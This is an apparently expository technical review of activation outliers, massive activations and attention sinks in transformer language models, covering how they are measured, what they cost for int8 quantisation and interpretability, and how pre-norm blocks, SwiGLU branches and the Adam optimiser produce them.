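# Normalisation placement, QK-norm and hypersphere-normalised transformers for training without activation outliers

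## What activation outliers are and how they are measured

Activation outliers are numbers inside a trained neural network that are far larger than the numbers around them. They occur in most large transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) as a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates that vector layer by layer. Most activations stay within a narrow range, but those in a few channels (fixed positions in the vector) grow to tens, hundreds or thousands of times the usual size, sometimes on nearly every token and sometimes on only one or two. These outliers appear during training, and the finished model depends on them, so setting a handful to zero can ruin its predictions.

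Outliers waste the precision of the compact number formats that make models cheaper to run. They also make a model's internals harder to study, because a few channels dominate comparisons between vectors. Several groups have therefore tried to train transformers that never develop outliers. Most proposals move normalisation (the step that rescales a vector to a standard size), apply it to different vectors, remove it, or extend it to the whole network. Whether a proposal succeeds depends a good deal on how outliers are defined, because the word covers several phenomena and the usual measures do not all respond to the same one.

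### The parts of a transformer block

The model carries a vector of width $d$, called the residual stream, for each token from the first layer to the last. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that appears throughout this literature, $d$ is 4,096. Each of its 32 layers has an attention branch, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward branch, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each branch reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Because the stream changes only by addition, a large value that one branch adds stays there until a later branch adds its negative.

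Norm layers keep the inputs of the branches at a steady size. The original kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and a learned shift to each channel:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_j,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

The scale $\gamma$ is the gain and the shift $\beta$ is the bias. Training starts with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. Most recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which drops the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

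$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}}$$

In practice, both formulas include a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm gives every vector the length $\sqrt d$, so no entry of its output can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 at width 4,096. Because RMSNorm divides every entry by the same root mean square, one large entry shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector of this width has one entry of 3,818 and the rest are 1, its root mean square is about 59.7. After RMSNorm, the large entry is almost exactly 64 and every other entry is about 0.017.

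The position of the norm layer matters as much as its formula. Most large language models use pre-norm blocks, which normalise what a branch reads and leave alone what it writes:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell\big(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream before branch $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the branch. Nothing in the equation limits the size of $h$. The model normalises the stream itself only once, just before computing its prediction.

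Inside an attention branch, several heads work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vectors by learned matrices to produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is a softmax over dot products:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\big)}$$

where $d_h$ is the width of the head. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors under these weights. The scaled dot products inside the exponentials are the attention logits. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because a language model may look only at the current token and earlier ones.

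This formula makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so a head must distribute all of that weight even when no token is relevant. The first token is the only one that every token can attend to, and it can attend only to itself, so $A_{1,1}$ is always 1.

### Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) gave what they believed was the first report that a transformer's performance depends on a few regular outliers. They studied BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in masked words, and several of its relatives. They searched the learned parameters for channels in which both the gain and the bias of a layer's last LayerNorm lay at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. The base version of BERT had two such channels out of 768. Setting the gains and biases of those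 two channels to zero, 48 numbers in all, raised the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen channels gave a loss of 2.31.

A year later Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same kind of channel in models that predict the next word, up to 13 billion parameters, this time by looking at the activations directly. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude reached 6.0 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because, once they kept every channel that reached it in 16-bit precision, converting the rest of the model to 8 bits no longer did any harm. In a model of 6.7 billion parameters they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all of them in just six channels. The spread of outliers looked sudden when plotted against model size, with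 the share of affected layers jumping from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but smooth when plotted against how well the model predicts text. There is therefore little reason to assume that smaller models are safe because of their size.

An outlier feature is a channel that is large on many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparser and far more extreme kind of outlier. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found at most four very large values among roughly 40,000. The largest was 2,622, against a median magnitude of 0.2. These values sat in two fixed channels and on two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. Later authors also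 call a massive activation a spike. Setting the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over many texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first one, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks are defined by attention weights, not activations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) credits the name to Xiao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, and reports sinks in models as small as 14 million parameters. A sink token's value vector tends to be short, so the token adds little to the head's output despite its large attention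 weight. Sinks and spikes usually occur at the same tokens, which is the main reason people treat them as the same thing. In Llama 2 7B, for example, attention concentrates on the two spike tokens from the layer after the spikes appear.

Outlier features and spike channels are separate in some models but overlap in others. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a slightly adapted version of the definition from *LLM.int8()* to Llama 2 and found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which was a spike channel. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four recent open models and found one channel in Qwen3-235B, number 1423, that exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also persistently large on most other tokens. They call a persistently large channel a residual sink, which is an outlier feature in the terms used here.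 Models that have one of the three phenomena without the others are better evidence of how separate the phenomena are.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | yes | yes, above 1,000 in two channels | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | weak | none prominent; maximum 38.5 | yes |
| GPT-OSS | none on real tokens | none | yes |

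Qwen3-Next has a learned gate on its attention output, and GPT-OSS has a learned term in the softmax that absorbs spare weight. With these changes, both models lack massive activations but still have outlier features. Checking GPT-OSS only for massive activations would therefore miss its outliers. Qiu and colleagues based these findings on averages over all layers, which show clear cases but could hide an outlier present in only a few layers.

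### What an outlier costs

Running a model in 8-bit integers (int8) roughly halves its memory compared with 16-bit numbers. The simplest conversion, absolute-maximum or absmax quantisation, finds the largest magnitude in a tensor, multiplies every entry by 127 divided by that magnitude, and rounds to the nearest whole number. To recover the values, the program divides by the same factor. The largest entry therefore sets the spacing of the grid on which every other entry must land. Take four values of ordinary size, and then add a fifth value of 60 to the same tensor:

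| Original value | Recovered, largest entry 2.0 | Recovered, largest entry 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.205 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.803 | −0.945 |
| 1.5 | 1.496 | 1.417 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 1.890 |

In the middle column, the grid spacing is 2/127, or about 0.016, and every error is below 0.005. In the right-hand column, the spacing is 60/127, or about 0.47. The smallest value rounds to zero, and the other three have errors of 6 to 18 per cent. The effect is more severe in Llama 2 7B, where the largest entry of 2,622 gives a spacing of 20.6, so everything below 10.3 in magnitude rounds to zero. The hundredth-largest value in that hidden state was 10.6, so a single scale for the whole tensor would round all but about a hundred values to zero.

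Using more than one scale can limit the damage, but how well this works depends on the kind of outlier. If each token has its own scale, a massive activation affects only the token it sits on, but an outlier feature coarsens the grid for nearly every token because it is present on nearly all of them. Dettmers and colleagues saw this in their 13-billion-parameter model, which had a perplexity of 12.45 in full precision. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, and lower is better.) Perplexity was 19.08 with one absmax scale per tensor, and still 16.48 with separate scales for each token and each column of the weight matrix. It returned to 12.45 only when they also separated out the outlier channels and multiplied them in 16 bits. This requires running two kinds of arithmetic side by side, which an outlier-free architecture would make unnecessary.

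Outliers complicate interpretability work by distorting comparisons between vectors. A standard way to test whether a model treats two tokens alike is to take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose two tokens both hold 3,818 in one channel of 4,096, and unrelated values of magnitude 1 in all the others. Their cosine is 0.9997, although they share only the spike. Outlier features have a weaker version of this effect across the whole vocabulary. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in the outlier channels on up to 95% of tokens in their sample. Earlier work had observed that BERT's vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Kovaleva and colleagues judged the outlier channels the likely cause, since removing them left the vectors spread out much more evenly.

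### Kurtosis, max-median ratio and spike magnitude

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures that do not depend on the architecture or the overall size of the activations. Both start from a matrix $X$ with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ channels.

For kurtosis, one first computes the root mean square of each channel over all tokens, $s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{a} X_{a,j}^2}$. Kurtosis is then the fourth moment of these $d$ numbers divided by the square of their second moment:

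$$\text{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j} s_j^2\Big)^2}$$

If all channels have the same root mean square, the result is 1. If a single channel holds practically everything, the result approaches $d$. (This is not the kurtosis of a statistics textbook, which subtracts the mean first and equals 3 for a normal distribution.)

The max-median ratio looks at one token at a time. It divides the token's largest absolute value by its median absolute value, then aggregates the results over tokens:

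$$\text{MMR}(X)=\text{Aggregate}_{a}\left(\frac{\max_j |X_{a,j}|}{\text{median}_j\,|X_{a,j}|}\right)$$

He and colleagues usually take the mean over tokens and note that the median or the maximum would also work. The ratio has a minimum of 1, when all entries of a token have equal magnitude, and no upper limit.

The simplest measure is the largest absolute value anywhere in the residual stream, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report as the "spike" in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. It reached 3,818 in their reference model, a Llama-style pre-norm transformer with 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, which they trained on 100 billion tokens.

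In a test case with 4,096 tokens at width 4,096, every entry equals 1 except for one entry of 3,818 on one token. The squared root mean square is $(4{,}095+3{,}818^2)/4{,}096\approx 3{,}559.9$ for the affected channel and 1 for every other channel. The second moment over channels is $(4{,}095+3{,}559.9)/4{,}096\approx 1.869$, and the fourth is $(4{,}095+3{,}559.9^2)/4{,}096\approx 3{,}094.9$. Kurtosis is therefore $3{,}094.9/1.869^2$, or about 886. The max-median ratio is 3,818 on one token and 1 on the other 4,095, so its mean is 7,913/4,096, or about 1.93.

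If there is no spike and one channel instead equals 20 on every token, the second and fourth moments become $4{,}495/4{,}096\approx 1.097$ and $164{,}095/4{,}096\approx 40.06$, so kurtosis is about 33. The max-median ratio is 20 on every token.

| Measure | One entry of 3,818 on one token | One channel at 20 on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 886 | 33 |
| Max-median ratio, mean over tokens | 1.93 | 20 |
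| Max-median ratio, median over tokens | 1 | 20 |
| Max-median ratio, maximum over tokens | 3,818 | 20 |
| Largest magnitude | 3,818 | 20 |

The spike is 27 times worse than the steady channel by kurtosis but ten times milder by the mean max-median ratio, and the median ratio does not detect it. All three results are valid, because the harm each outlier does depends on how the values are quantised. With one scale per tensor, the spike would be worse because every entry of 1 would round to zero, while the steady channel would use up between four and five of the eight bits. With one scale per token, the spike would affect only one token in 4,096, while the steady channel would affect them all. No single measure is enough to call a design free of outliers, because each tests for only one kind.

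The numbers also depend on choices that papers do not always state. One is the length of the text. A spike on the first token is one row in 4,096 in the example above, but one row in 64 if the evaluation uses short passages. Kurtosis then rises from 886 to about 3,950 and the mean max-median ratio from 1.93 to about 61, for the same model and the same spike. The steady channel scores the same at any length. Another choice is the order of averaging. He and colleagues average over tokens before they take moments. Someone who computed a kurtosis for each token and then averaged the results would get about 2.0 for the spike, where their formula gives 886. The position of the measurement matters as well, even within the residual stream. RMSNorm with all gains at 1 divides each token by its own size, which leaves every max-median ratio as it was. It pulls the spike down to 64, though, and the kurtosis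 of the same data falls from 886 to within a thousandth of 1. He and colleagues measure the stream before it enters the next norm layer, and figures taken after one are not comparable with theirs. (Keys, weights and gains can hold outliers too, which none of these readings would catch.)

Multiplying every activation by the same factor changes the largest magnitude but not kurtosis or the max-median ratio, which are both quotients. Dividing every value in the spike example by ten lowers the largest from 3,818 to 382, but kurtosis is still 886 and absmax quantisation behaves exactly as before. Conversely, if the spike stays at 3,818 and all other entries grow from 1 to 10, kurtosis falls from 886 to 1.3 while the largest magnitude stays the same. Since changing the placement of norm layers can easily change the scale of the whole residual stream, a design can improve one measure without improving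 the other. The first half of the criterion for massive activations also depends on scale, so a model whose ordinary activations are around 0.01 could have values 5,000 times larger that still fall below the cut-off of 100.

Only an outlier's relative size matters for integer formats with a fitted scale, while its absolute size matters for 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose range ends a little above 65,000. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that large outliers make 16-bit training unstable because they can exceed this range, but did not test it.

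He and colleagues tested how well kurtosis predicts the loss in quality from int8 quantisation. They trained fifteen versions of a 125-million-parameter model, combining three block designs with five optimiser settings, and converted the weights and activations of each to int8. Perplexity rose by less than 2 points in all nine versions with a kurtosis below 17. Above 25, kurtosis was a much less reliable guide to the increase. Perplexity rose from 16.0 to 63.4 in a pre-norm model with a kurtosis of 25.6, but only from 15.1 to 18.7 in a model with a gated attention branch and a kurtosis of 28.8. Even among the pre-norm models, one with a kurtosis of 43.6 ended with a perplexity of 216, while one with a kurtosis of 61.4 ended with 59. Low kurtosis therefore looks like good evidence that int8 will work, at least at this small scale, while high kurtosis is a warning sign but a poor guide to how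 much perplexity will rise.

### The sink ratio

Attention sinks need a measure of their own, since none of the figures above involves attention weights. The usual one comes from Gu and colleagues. For a text of $T$ tokens, they compute the average attention that token $k$ receives in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, counting only the tokens that can see it:

$$\alpha_k^{\ell,h}=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{i,k}^{\ell,h}$$

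A head counts as having a sink at token $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The sink ratio is the share of all heads in all layers that pass:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(\alpha_k^{\ell,h}>\epsilon\big)$$

with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer. They set $\epsilon=0.3$ and $T=64$, and mostly report the first token, $k=1$. On natural text this gives 77.0% for GPT2-XL, 92.5% for Llama 2 7B and 99.0% for Llama 3 8B.

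Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and because the result depends less on text length than it does with higher thresholds. If every token spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, the first token would receive an average of 0.074 at a length of 64, so a head has to give it about four times the even share to reach the threshold. At a length of 4,096 the even share is 0.002, which is why the length has to stay fixed in any comparison. The exact threshold seems to matter less. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), which studies how changes to position encoding and to attention weights affect sinks, repeated its main comparisons at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and found the same trends. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the measure, again at 0.3, to a model family without softmax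 attention by treating each channel's implicit mixing matrix as if it were a head.

The choice of text can affect the ratio more than the threshold does. In Llama 3 8B, random tokens barely lower the ratio, to 91.2%, but a single token repeated 64 times lowers it to zero, even though the model has not lost its sinks. Identical tokens have identical hidden states in this architecture, so they all carry the massive activation, and the attention that would have gone to the first token spreads over the whole sequence.

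Papers that cite this measure do not always compute it the same way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say they follow Gu and colleagues and keep both $\epsilon=0.3$ and $T=64$, but they divide by $T$ for every token and count a head if any token in the first half of the text passes the threshold. The two averages are the same for the first token, so on the same attention weights their version of the ratio can only be equal or higher. Their reference model still scores only 46.0%, about half the value for Llama 2 7B, so the formula cannot explain the gap. The short training run is a likelier cause, since the same model reached 63.3% after 200 billion tokens, twice the original budget. It is therefore much safer to rank architectures by sink ratios from one study, on one training budget, than by ratios from different papers.

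The longer run also shows that sinks and spikes can move in opposite directions without any change in architecture. The sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, while the largest activation fell by about half, from 3,818 to 1,848.

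## Why pre-norm transformers grow outliers

A pre-norm block doesn't limit the size of the residual stream, so outliers can grow. But this alone doesn't explain why a few enormous values appear in fixed channels on the first token while values almost everywhere else stay ordinary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most detailed explanation. They traced the spikes in several already trained models back to particular weights, then trained a series of models to see which design choices change the spikes.

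### The life cycle of a spike

Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest channel magnitudes across the branches of each model. The magnitudes jump in one or two early branches, stay almost level through the middle of the network and drop back to ordinary size near the end. The spike persists because the residual stream changes only by addition, and the middle branches typically add values to the spike channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. The magnitudes drop when a late branch adds a value of about the same size with the opposite sign.

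| Model | Number of branches | Branches that add the spike | Branches that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Even numbers are feed-forward branches and odd numbers are attention branches. In these four models the spike always starts in a feed-forward branch, although in Qwen3 14B an attention branch removes it. Without the cancellation, the final norm layer would shrink all the spike token's other channels to almost nothing just before the prediction. He et al. suggested that a model could hardly learn useful predictions from such vectors, and also found that the most extreme outliers rarely sit in the last layers.

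### The feed-forward branch as an amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward design known as SwiGLU. It multiplies the normalised input $\tilde h$ by two matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth gate called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and maps the product back to the width of the residual stream:

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\Big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\Big),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

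For large positive $z$, SiLU returns almost exactly $z$. Using 1,024 sampled sentences, Sun and colleagues found that spike tokens in Llama 2 7B are in this range at the branches that add and cancel the spike. For those tokens SiLU can be left out, and what remains is a product of two linear functions of the input. Output channel $k$ is then a quadratic form:

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k\approx\tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\,w_{\text{up}}^{(i)\top}$$

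where $w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ and $w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th rows of the two input matrices, written as column vectors. Only the symmetric part, $S_k=\frac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, affects the result. In spike channels, $S_k$ has a single eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ that is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s_\star$ is its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ is the angle between $s_\star$ and $\tilde h$, then

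$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_\star\,(s_\star^\top\tilde h)^2=\lambda_\star\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

because $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$ after RMSNorm. (The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, evidently a slip, since the line before it contains a square.)

At width 4,096, an eigenvalue of 0.64 would be enough to produce a value of 2,621 in a perfectly aligned token, close to the 2,622 reported for Llama 2 7B. For a token pointing in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the same channel would receive about 0.64 on average. The branch can therefore write thousands for one token and very little for the rest. The approximation fails for a token pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Its $\cos^2\theta$ is also 1, but SiLU maps large negative inputs to almost zero, so no spike appears.

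The weights show the same pattern. In the spike channels, $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries at certain intermediate positions, and the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed those positions are almost parallel. All the spike channels of a model also share nearly the same $s_\star$, so a token aligned with it produces spikes in all of them at once. Spikes therefore recur in the same channels, and in nearly the same proportions because the eigenvalues fix the ratios between them.

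### Why the first token sets it off

Alignment with $s_\star$ depends far more on position than on meaning. Sun and colleagues placed every item in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text and counted how many produced a spike. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did, and the share was at least 98.4% in every model. The same items rarely spiked further into a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) had stayed close to their starting values, probably because training had rarely updated them.

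Because the first token attends only to itself, every head returns that token's own value vector, and the attention branch reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\,\tilde h_1=M\tilde h_1$$

where $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the value vector of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it back to the residual stream. For later tokens the output is a mixture of value vectors that changes with the text. Up to the branch that adds the spike, the first token's vector depends on nothing but which token it is, and training can shape the early weights so that it ends up near $s_\star$. The same reasoning explains why every copy spikes in a text that repeats a single token, since averaging identical value vectors returns the same vector.

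This explanation is incomplete. A fixed matrix can send 31,887 different embeddings towards one direction only if it strongly amplifies something they share. Sun and colleagues demonstrate the convergence but do not identify the shared component.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same state indirectly. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the gain vector of the early norm layers, so they leave those layers with larger values than other tokens. In several early heads, each delimiter then attends mostly to itself. A token that attends almost only to itself goes through nearly the same fixed matrix as the first token, so it can reach $s_\star$ in the same way.

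### From spike to sink

Once a token has a spike, the next norm layer shrinks its other channels to almost nothing. Two tokens with spikes in the same channels and proportions therefore give the next branch almost identical inputs, even if their other channels differ. In Llama 2 7B the cosine similarity between different spike tokens rises to nearly 1 after the branch that adds the spike.

Their keys become nearly identical too. A key is a matrix times the normalised vector, and with only the few spike channels $C$ contributing,

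$$k=W_K\tilde h\approx\sum_{j\in C}\tilde h_j\,W_K e_j$$

where $W_K e_j$ is the column of $W_K$ that multiplies channel $j$. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head. Because the key hardly changes from text to text, training can align a head's queries with it, which gives the spike token a large attention logit every time. That head then has a sink. In heads whose queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, attention follows the content instead.

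Sun and colleagues illustrate this geometry with t-SNE plots of one head of each kind, but these plots are weak evidence because they squeeze many dimensions into two and distort distances. Their test with narrower heads is more convincing. When they split the same total attention width of 4,096 into 512 heads of width 8 instead of 32 heads of width 128, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 11.0% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,205. Narrow heads have fewer dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others. This mechanism explains how spikes help to form sinks, but sinks can also form without it, since normalisation changes that remove most of the spike leave the sink ratio largely intact.

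### Changing the feed-forward branch and the optimiser

The baseline model for these tests follows the Llama recipe, with 32 layers, a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Sun and colleagues trained it on DCLM, a large collection of web text, using AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. It also applies weight decay, set here to 0.1, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The learning rate rose to $3\times10^{-4}$ and then declined to a tenth of that.

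The paper's appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which is 10 billion tokens rather than the stated 100 billion, so at least one figure must be wrong. Sun and colleagues changed one group of settings at a time and measured the results on text from C4, another web collection. Their tables give one result per setting and don't show how much it would vary between random seeds, so small differences are weak evidence.

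Their first target was the SwiGLU branch:

| Feed-forward branch | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None, attention branches only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Spikes evidently do not require the quadratic amplifier. GeLU is a smooth gate much like SiLU, but the branch in this test applies it to a single projection instead of multiplying two. The quadratic form above therefore does not describe this branch, yet it produced a spike 88% as large. A network without feed-forward branches still produced a spike of 637. Sun and colleagues conclude that the type of branch affects how efficiently a model builds a spike but does not cause it. Linear and attention branches build the spike gradually over many layers, while SwiGLU and GeLU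 can build it in one step. All four versions share the pre-norm residual stream, where these contributions can add up without limit.

The optimiser settings changed the size of the spike even more:

| Changed setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate divided by four | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
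| Learning rate multiplied by four | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| AdamW's $\beta_2$ at 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| AdamW's $\beta_2$ at 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

Here $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the influence of old gradients decays in the running estimate of gradient size. The largest activation varies more than eightfold across these runs, with no consistent relation to perplexity or the sink ratio. Removing weight decay more than tripled the spike, while the sink ratio fell. Sun and colleagues point out that a larger spike makes little difference to attention beyond a certain size, because the normalised vector is already almost constant. For example, at width 4,096 with all other entries at 1, RMSNorm maps spikes of 3,818 and 12,275 to almost the same value, about 64.

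If one architecture's spike is half as large as another's, the difference may come from the optimiser settings rather than the architecture. Doubling either the memory length set by $\beta_2$ or the token budget can change the spike's size as much as a modest design change can.

### Kurtosis and the similarity of tokens

The life cycle above concerns massive activations. He et al. studied outlier features using an exact relation between kurtosis and the similarity of token vectors. The relation uses the matrix $X$ from the definition of kurtosis, with $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that its squared entries average 1, which leaves kurtosis unchanged.

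The matrix $X^\top X$ contains the inner products between channels. Its $j$-th diagonal entry is $\sum_a X_{a,j}^2=n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the root mean square of channel $j$. With the mean square at 1, the denominator of kurtosis is also 1, which leaves

$$\text{Kurt}(X)=\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4=\frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_j\big(X^\top X\big)_{jj}^2$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner products between tokens. The trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

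$$\text{Tr}\big(X^\top X\,X^\top X\big)=\text{Tr}\big(XX^\top\,XX^\top\big)$$

For a symmetric matrix, the trace of the square equals the sum of all squared entries. Separating the diagonal entries on the left from the rest gives the identity:

$$n^2d\cdot\text{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}\big(XX^\top\big)_{ab}^2$$

If all tokens have equal length, the right-hand side is $d^2$ times the sum of the squared cosines between them. It equals $nd^2$ when the tokens are orthogonal and $n^2d^2$ when they all point the same way, which is called rank collapse. Because the second term on the left cannot be negative, kurtosis is at most $d$ times the mean squared cosine over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. Dissimilar tokens therefore keep kurtosis low, while rank collapse raises the upper bound to $d$. The way token similarities change with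 depth is called signal propagation, and deep transformers tend towards rank collapse even before training.

Whether kurtosis reaches the ceiling is a separate matter, as matrices with two tokens and two channels show:

| Token vectors | Kurtosis | Kurtosis term, $n^2d\cdot\text{Kurt}$ | Products between different channels | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(\sqrt2,0)$ | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
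| $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\sqrt2)$ | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Within each of the first two matrices the rows are identical, so the tokens are equally similar in both. However, one matrix has the highest kurtosis possible at this width and the other has the lowest. In $(1,1)$ the channels carry the same signal, and the products between channels make up the part of the sum that kurtosis does not. Outlier features can therefore occur when signal propagation is poor, but poor propagation does not guarantee them. When the tokens are orthogonal and have equal length, kurtosis must be 1.

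In the last matrix the second token is zero, so the high kurtosis comes from one token having a much larger norm than the other, not from similarity between tokens. This is closer to a massive activation. Signal propagation therefore explains outlier features better than it explains spikes on a single token.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the argument that similarity between tokens implies outliers is "not fully rigorous", for the reason the second matrix illustrates. They support it with measurements on a pre-norm model of 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW. The layer with the highest kurtosis was also the closest to rank collapse. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and its average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8. The two quantities rose and fell at similar points in training. This association does not establish which causes the other, and He and colleagues found that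 it depends on the optimiser.

### Why outliers line up with single channels

The vector $(1,1)$ is $(\sqrt2,0)$ rotated by 45 degrees, and nothing in the basic architecture favours either one. If the entire residual stream is rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the predictions stay the same. This is also true with RMSNorm, because with all gains at 1 it scales a vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length, and other gains can be absorbed into the matrix that follows.

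Real models nevertheless concentrate large values on individual channels. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed this to the way Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, scales each coordinate separately. They confidently ruled out layer normalisation and floating-point rounding errors as causes.

Leaving aside weight decay, Adam changes a weight by

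$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step this moves every weight by about $\eta$, however large or small its gradient. Suppose the gradient of two weights is $(10,1)$. Adam's first step is $-\eta(1,1)$, which points well away from the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the first lies along the gradient, the same gradient becomes $(10.05,0)$ and Adam's step becomes $-\eta(1,0)$, exactly along it. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by $-\eta$ and takes the same step in both cases. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, extends this to a whole training run. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and reverses the rotation, SGD gives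 the same model as before, while Adam gives a different one.

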